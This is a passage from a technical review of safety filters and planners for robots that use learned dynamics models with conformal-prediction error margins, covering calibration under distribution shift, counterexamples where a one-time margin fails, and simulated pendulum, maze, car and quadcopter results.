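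A separate test isolated the effect of the allowance for distribution shift. With L_R = 0, which amounts to ordinary calibration in each region, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Raising L_R lowered the rate to 0.3%. This is better evidence for a shift allowance than the quadcopter study, where the methods did not differ in safety. However, the guarantee requires a value of L_R known beforehand to be large enough, and this test only measured collision rates at different values.

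The guarantee is also narrower than the transfer theorem's. It covers each forecast step separately at 85%, so it gives no useful bound for a crossing that takes dozens of steps. The high success rates were measured and do not follow from this guarantee. An optimizing planner will also tend to choose regions whose calibrated bound happened to come out low, and a marginal guarantee for a given region does not account for that selection. With 200,000 calibration samples, the effect is probably small unless there are very many regions. The car's position, a pedestrian's two coordinates and nine planned speeds make twelve numbers, and splitting the range of each in half gives 4,096 regions with about 49 samples each on average. But merging regions into larger ones let the many easy low-speed cases pull down the bound for high speeds, and collisions increased.

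Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error distribution can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing. Their total variation allowance handles this better than a transfer term if few pedestrians switch, but it does worse when everyone moves a little. A single calibration needs data that cover the plans the car will later use, whereas the transfer method needs runs only from the controller already in service.

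## 2026: learned dynamics models inside safety filters

When a robot moves alone among fixed obstacles, no other agents react to it, but its safety margin can still change its prediction errors. The margin can make the robot brake harder and take longer detours, which can put it in the conditions where its learned dynamics model is least accurate.

### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions with a margin

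The safety filter described earlier requires an input u that satisfies

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

If every state in the robot's operating region has such an input, h is a robust control barrier function with margin r. When r = 0, h is an ordinary control barrier function for the model f̂.

A control Lyapunov function does the same job for stability. This function, V, is zero at the state that the robot should reach and positive everywhere else, so the controller has to make it shrink. The robust version requires an input with

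∇V(x) · f̂(x, u) + cV(x) ≤ −‖∇V(x)‖ r,

where c > 0 is the required rate of decay. With c = 0.5 per second, V must fall to about 8% of its initial value within five seconds. In most of these designs the input enters the model linearly, and a computer can find the smallest input, or the one closest to a proposed input, by solving a small quadratic program at each instant.

The safety proof bounds how fast h can fall along a run. Its rate of change is ∇h · f̂ + ∇h · ε, where ε is the model error. The filter keeps the first term at or above −γh + ‖∇h‖r. The second term is at least −‖∇h‖‖ε‖, a bound it reaches when the error points straight at the obstacle. As long as ‖ε‖ ≤ r, the sum is at least −γh, so h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)) and a run that starts safe stays safe. The same steps give V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) V(x(0)).

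Classical robust filters assume a known bound on the model error over all states and inputs. Their safety proof uses the bound only at the states and inputs that occur during the run, so bounding the largest error in each run is enough, and conformal prediction can do this.

### Calibrating the margin once

In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) record the largest model error in each calibration run of length T and use the conformal quantile q of these errors as the safety filter's margin. If the errors are exchangeable across runs and the filter always has a permitted input, the robot stays in the safe set throughout a new run of length T with probability at least 1 − α. A matching theorem gives the same probability bound for a Lyapunov function V decaying at the required rate.

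Their main example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must hold upright. They fitted polynomials of degree up to five to data on its motion, and a 90% target over five seconds gave q = 0.196. In 30 simulated runs starting from V = 1.3, the controller met the decay condition with this margin but not without one.

The margin also helped in three other simulations. In one, a car had to stay at least a second behind a leader driving at 15 metres per second. With q = 0.102, for a 95% target, it did so in all 30 runs, while the filter without a margin let it come too close. In the other two, neural networks learned h for a car steering around an obstacle and V for a pole balanced on a cart. These comparisons do not include coverage under the new controller, so they don't show whether q was still a valid 90% or 95% bound.

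The theorem assumes exchangeability. Hsu and Tsukamoto do not require every run to use the same inputs, so the calibration runs could come from a mixture of controllers. But the new run would then have to come from the same mixture, and in practice it comes from the one filter that uses q. Where exchangeability fails, Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest weighted conformal prediction, which gives lower coverage. A June 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restates the theorem for a single fixed policy, but that policy would have to enforce the margin before the calibration runs determine it.

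In the 2025 method, a neural network that has learned h may violate the barrier condition slightly in some states, so Hsu and Tsukamoto run the finished controller again and calibrate a second bound on the largest violation per run. The controller doesn't use this bound, so it causes no shift. Engineers could compute the model error on the same runs to check whether the original margin still covers it.

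### A margin that makes every run unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which one-time calibration fails completely. A robot at position x is safe as long as x ≥ 0, and the barrier function is h(x) = x. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the error is −(2 + x)u. Each run lasts two seconds and starts at a position drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

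1. *Calibration.* The controller always applies u = −0.3. The model predicts that this moves the robot toward the boundary, but the robot moves away from it, so every run is safe. The error is 0.3(2 + x), which grows as the robot moves away. The largest error in a run lies between 0.85 and 1.39, and its 90% quantile is 1.34.
2. *Deployment.* With γ = 0.5, the filter requires u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The proposed input of −0.3 violates this at every starting point, so the filter replaces it with 1.34 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.84.
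3. *Result.* In the model, a positive input pushes the robot away from the boundary. In reality it pushes the robot across. Even a run that starts at x = 1 becomes unsafe after about 0.63 seconds. The error is at least 2.5 at the start of every run, so coverage is zero.

The margin itself causes the failure. With r = 0, the filter would apply an input between −0.3 and 0, and the robot would never move toward the boundary. A different margin would not restore the guarantee. For any margin of 0.1 or more, the error starts out larger than the margin in the runs that begin nearest the boundary, which make up over 10% of the total. For any smaller margin, the filter leaves the input at −0.3 in the 20% of runs that start above x = 0.8, where the error is at least 0.84. Recalibrating under each new controller therefore cannot reach 90% coverage. At the boundary, a margin of r leads to an error of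 2r, so the loop gain is at least 2.

This case is unusual because the model has the sign of the control effect wrong. Engineers would probably notice during calibration, when the robot moved opposite to the predicted direction and an input of 0.3 produced errors above 1.

One-time calibration can also leave a filter unsafe when the model's error is less extreme than a wrong sign. Suppose a robot's motors deliver only 60% of the commanded velocity, and a current pushes the robot toward an obstacle at 0.3 metres per second. The model is again dx/dt = u, but the true dynamics are dx/dt = 0.6u − 0.3. If the motors are off during calibration, every error is 0.3, so q = 0.3. At the boundary, the filter then commands 0.3 metres per second, the motors deliver 0.18, and the robot drifts out of the safe set at 0.12 metres per second. The error has risen to 0.42. A larger margin can repair this filter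 because the loop gain is only 0.4. The equation r = 0.3 + 0.4r has the solution r = 0.5 metres per second, at which the motors exactly cancel the current. No margin can repair the first example, because its model has the wrong sign.

### Comparing two feedback controllers

The proof of the transfer method for planners compared two fixed input sequences. A safety filter chooses each input from the current state, so a small difference in position changes the next input, which changes the position again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extend the proof to cover this feedback.

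Let D be the largest difference between the inputs that the old and new controllers would apply in the same state, over all states the robot might reach. Start both controllers from the same state. The gap between the two runs grows at a rate of at most Λ times the gap plus L_u D, where

Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

Here L_x and L_u limit how much the robot's true rate of motion changes per unit change in its state and input, and L_π limits how much the controller's input changes per unit change in state. Solving the inequality gives a gap of at most L_u D(e^(Λt) − 1)/Λ at time t. The model error depends on the state and the input, with corresponding limits L_εx and L_εu, so the two runs' error scores differ by at most β_T D, where

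β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu L_π) L_u (e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ.

The loop gain is again κ = β_T L_U, where L_U now bounds how much the filter's input changes per unit change in the margin. The update rule for planners and its calibration-conditional guarantee also apply to safety filters, and the guarantee covers stability as well as safety.

This argument suits filters better than planners, for which L_U is often infinite. A filter solves a convex problem with a single solution at each state, so under standard regularity conditions the control input it returns changes gradually with the margin.

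The weak point is that the loop gain grows exponentially with the length of the run. If L_u, L_π and L_U are 1, L_x is 0, and both error limits are 0.1, the gain is about 0.44 for a one-second run, 30 for five seconds and 4,400 for ten. For runs longer than 1.7 seconds, the gain exceeds 1 and the formula for expanding the margin no longer applies.

Estimating β_T from data is more practical here than with pedestrians. In the setting of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, only the starting state is random, so engineers can return the robot to the same starting state and repeat the run with a different margin. A real robot would repeat its runs only approximately.

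### A pendulum, a maze and a quadcopter

The paper compares four options in simulation: no margin, a margin calibrated once, a margin recalibrated each round without a transfer term, and a margin set by the transfer rule. The target coverage is 90%. The last column gives the share of runs that met the stability condition for the pendulum or avoided collisions in the maze.

| Test | Method | Final margin | Coverage | Stable or safe |
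|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum | One calibration | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibration | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Transfer rule | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | No margin | 0 | – | 26% |
| Maze | One calibration | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Maze | Recalibration | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Maze | Transfer rule | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

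The pendulum is the one from Hsu and Tsukamoto, but the model is cruder, so the margin is larger than their 0.196. One calibration was enough because the errors hardly depended on the controller, probably because each run starts at the edge of the region and moves inward. If a polynomial model is least accurate at the edge, the largest error occurs at the start, before the controller has affected the state. The experiment used κ = 0.8 for the transfer rule, and the margin settled even though this is above the limit of 1/3 in the convergence theorem.

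Each run in the maze mentioned earlier lasts 12 seconds. In the model, the robot moves exactly as commanded, but in the simulation a vortex near each obstacle rotates its motion by up to 32 degrees. The errors are so similar from run to run that a small change in the margin can change coverage a lot. The transfer rule's margin is only 6% larger than the margin calibrated only once, but its coverage is 33 percentage points higher.

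Recalibration's 87.2% coverage points to a remaining shift between the last two controllers, because sampling error does not explain the shortfall. With 200 runs per round and δ = 0.05, the method sets q at the 198th smallest score, which should cover about 98% of new runs if the controller does not change. This high rank also explains much of the transfer rule's 99.8% coverage, which is well above the target.

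The direction of the errors probably explains why none of the three margins led to a collision. The filter allows for an error pointing straight at the obstacle, but a vortex that rotates the motion by 32 degrees pushes the robot mostly sideways and reduces its speed in the intended direction by only about 15%. The maze results confirm that one-time calibration can lose coverage in a filter, but they don't show that the better method is safer.

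The paper also sets κ = 0.3 without showing where that value comes from. The robot's nominal controller alone makes Λ at least 0.6 per second, so e^(ΛT) is more than 1,300 over 12 seconds, and the formula for β_T would give a loop gain in the hundreds. A value of 0.3 may well describe how the errors respond near the final margin, but the paper doesn't prove that it is an upper bound.

In the quadcopter test in the paper's appendix, distribution shift makes one-time calibration too cautious. A pretrained policy flies the quadcopter toward a goal but has no information about the columns in the way, so avoiding them is left entirely to a safety filter. A wide margin makes the quadcopter stop and start abruptly. The model omits the damping that matters in such maneuvers, so its errors grow with the margin. At the initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole obstacle field.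 Calibrating on those runs gave a margin of q = 0.671, at which the quadcopter entered the field but got stuck. The transfer rule kept shrinking the margin until the quadcopter could pass safely between the columns.

Without a margin, however, the calibrated error was about 250, because the quadcopter hit the columns and the model does not include collisions. Between margins of 0 and 2, it therefore changed by about 125 per unit of margin, far more than the κ = 0.6 used in the paper. That κ can be valid only for margins large enough to prevent collisions. Binny and Dixit start with a margin of zero, which is a poor choice for this robot because no useful filter could enforce a margin of 250.

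### Bounds that grow away from the data

A designer can also make the error bound depend on the state and input instead of the controller. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) does this in a model predictive controller for robots that sometimes have to leave the region where engineers collected data. A neural network predicts an ellipsoid describing the shape and typical size of the model error at each state and input, and weighted conformal prediction then scales it. The planner optimises the route together with a feedback law that corrects deviations from it, and keeps the tube of states reachable under these errors clear of obstacles.

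A calibration point at distance d from the planned state and input gets weight ρ^d, for a chosen ρ between 0 and 1, and the unseen point gets weight 1. These weights are not likelihood ratios like those described earlier. Far from the data, the calibration weights shrink, so the unseen point's share of the total weight grows and the bound rises. With a 15-step plan and a total failure probability of 10%, each step may fail with probability 1/150, so the bound is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 149. With 2,250 calibration points all at the same distance, the bound becomes infinite once each point's weight drops below about 0.066.

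Such weights reduce the effect of a shift without removing it. Coverage at each planned point is at least 1 − α minus a coverage gap, which depends on how much the error scores at the calibration points differ in distribution from the score at that point. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between two score distributions is at most a constant times the distance between the points. The gap is then at most twice that constant times the weighted average distance to the calibration points. A gap of one percentage point per step adds up to 15 points over a 15-step plan. The failure probabilities also add up as the robot replans, reaching 100% after 150 control steps even without any gap, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

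The assumption is harder to satisfy than it appears, because the paper's true dynamics are deterministic. The error at a given state and input is therefore a single number, and the total variation distance between point masses at two different numbers is 1, however close the numbers are. The assumption requires either random errors, which the paper's dynamics do not produce, or a distance that depends on how far apart the errors are.

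The theorem also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states the robot visits. But the planner computes its route from bounds based on those data, and it adds new observations to them during the run. A plan into unfamiliar territory gets a larger bound, which is an advantage over a single margin but doesn't remove the dependence between data and controller. The paper acknowledges that the online additions may violate independence and argues that the theorem is adequate when the calibration set is large.

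In one test, a simulated car had data from two separate strips of ground and had to cross the gap between them, where steering and acceleration behaved differently. In ten runs with each controller, the car failed twice with ordinary predictive control, once with an error ball of the same shape everywhere, and never with the ellipsoids. Its average minimum distance from the obstacle's center was 1.46 metres with the ellipsoids and 1.32 with ordinary control, but planning took about 130 milliseconds per step instead of 54. A simulated quadcopter completed eight of ten flights with the method and four of ten without it. One of the method's two failures was a numerical problem, not a crash. The differences in failures and distance all favor the method, but with ten runs each they could be due to chance.

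Another test shows that the bound is least reliable when a car starts outside the training region. The car's errors at first fell outside the ellipsoid and returned to it only as new observations arrived, so the bound was too small when it was most needed. Smaller calibration sets gave wider tubes and kept the errors inside more often, as expected when the unseen point has a larger share of the weight.

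### Known dynamics with unknown noise

D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, start from an easier problem, in which the robot's dynamics are known but the distribution of the random disturbances is not. A neural network learns both a feedback controller that makes the robot track any planned path and a distance measure under which the tracking error should shrink to a fraction λ of its previous size at every step, a property called contraction. In their car simulation λ was 0.21, so apart from new noise, about a fifth of the error should remain after each step.

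If V_k is the tracking error at step k, then

V_(k+1) ≤ λV_k + a_k,

where a_k combines the new disturbance with any amount by which the learned controller misses the required shrinkage. The error score adds up these terms with powers of λ as discounts, and its calibrated quantile tells the planner how far to keep the planned path from obstacles. Because old disturbances fade, the bound does not grow with the length of the run, unlike the exponential in the transfer method.

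The published score applies the discounts in the wrong order, so the newest disturbances count least, when by the inequality above the oldest should. If the terms a_k are independent and have the same distribution, the sum has the same distribution in either order and the quantile is still correct. If the learned controller performs worse on some parts of the route, the quantile can be wrong.

A closed-loop shift can occur here too, because the calibration runs follow random paths, whereas the deployed robot follows a path that an optimiser chose using the calibrated bound. The theorem allows for this with weighted conformal prediction and assumes that the coverage gap stays below a known limit. D'Silva and Tsukamoto say this limit cannot be known in advance. In their experiments they used ordinary unweighted calibration because the shift was minimal. A minimal shift is plausible with known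 dynamics and strong contraction. The tracking error then depends mostly on the last few disturbances and little on the path, so the feedback controller in effect keeps the loop gain low.

The simulated car drove past an obstacle and a wall 200 times. The test used 20 calibration runs and permitted a failure rate of 10% at each time step. At the worst time step, no runs violated the constraints under uniform noise, and 1.5% did under noise with occasional large jolts. A baseline that approximated the noise as Gaussian and used a different feedback controller had failure rates of 10% and 20.5%, and took 104 seconds to plan instead of 1.7. Twenty runs are very few for calibration, though. The bound is the second-largest of the 20 scores, and about 7% of calibration sets this size would give less than 80% coverage.

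A small Crazyflie drone also made 15 flights of 7.5 seconds each among real obstacles. It stayed inside the predicted region every time, which supports a success rate of at least 82% with 95% confidence. The calibration disturbances for these flights came from a Gaussian fitted to earlier trial flights, so calibration and deployment differed in noise as well as in paths.
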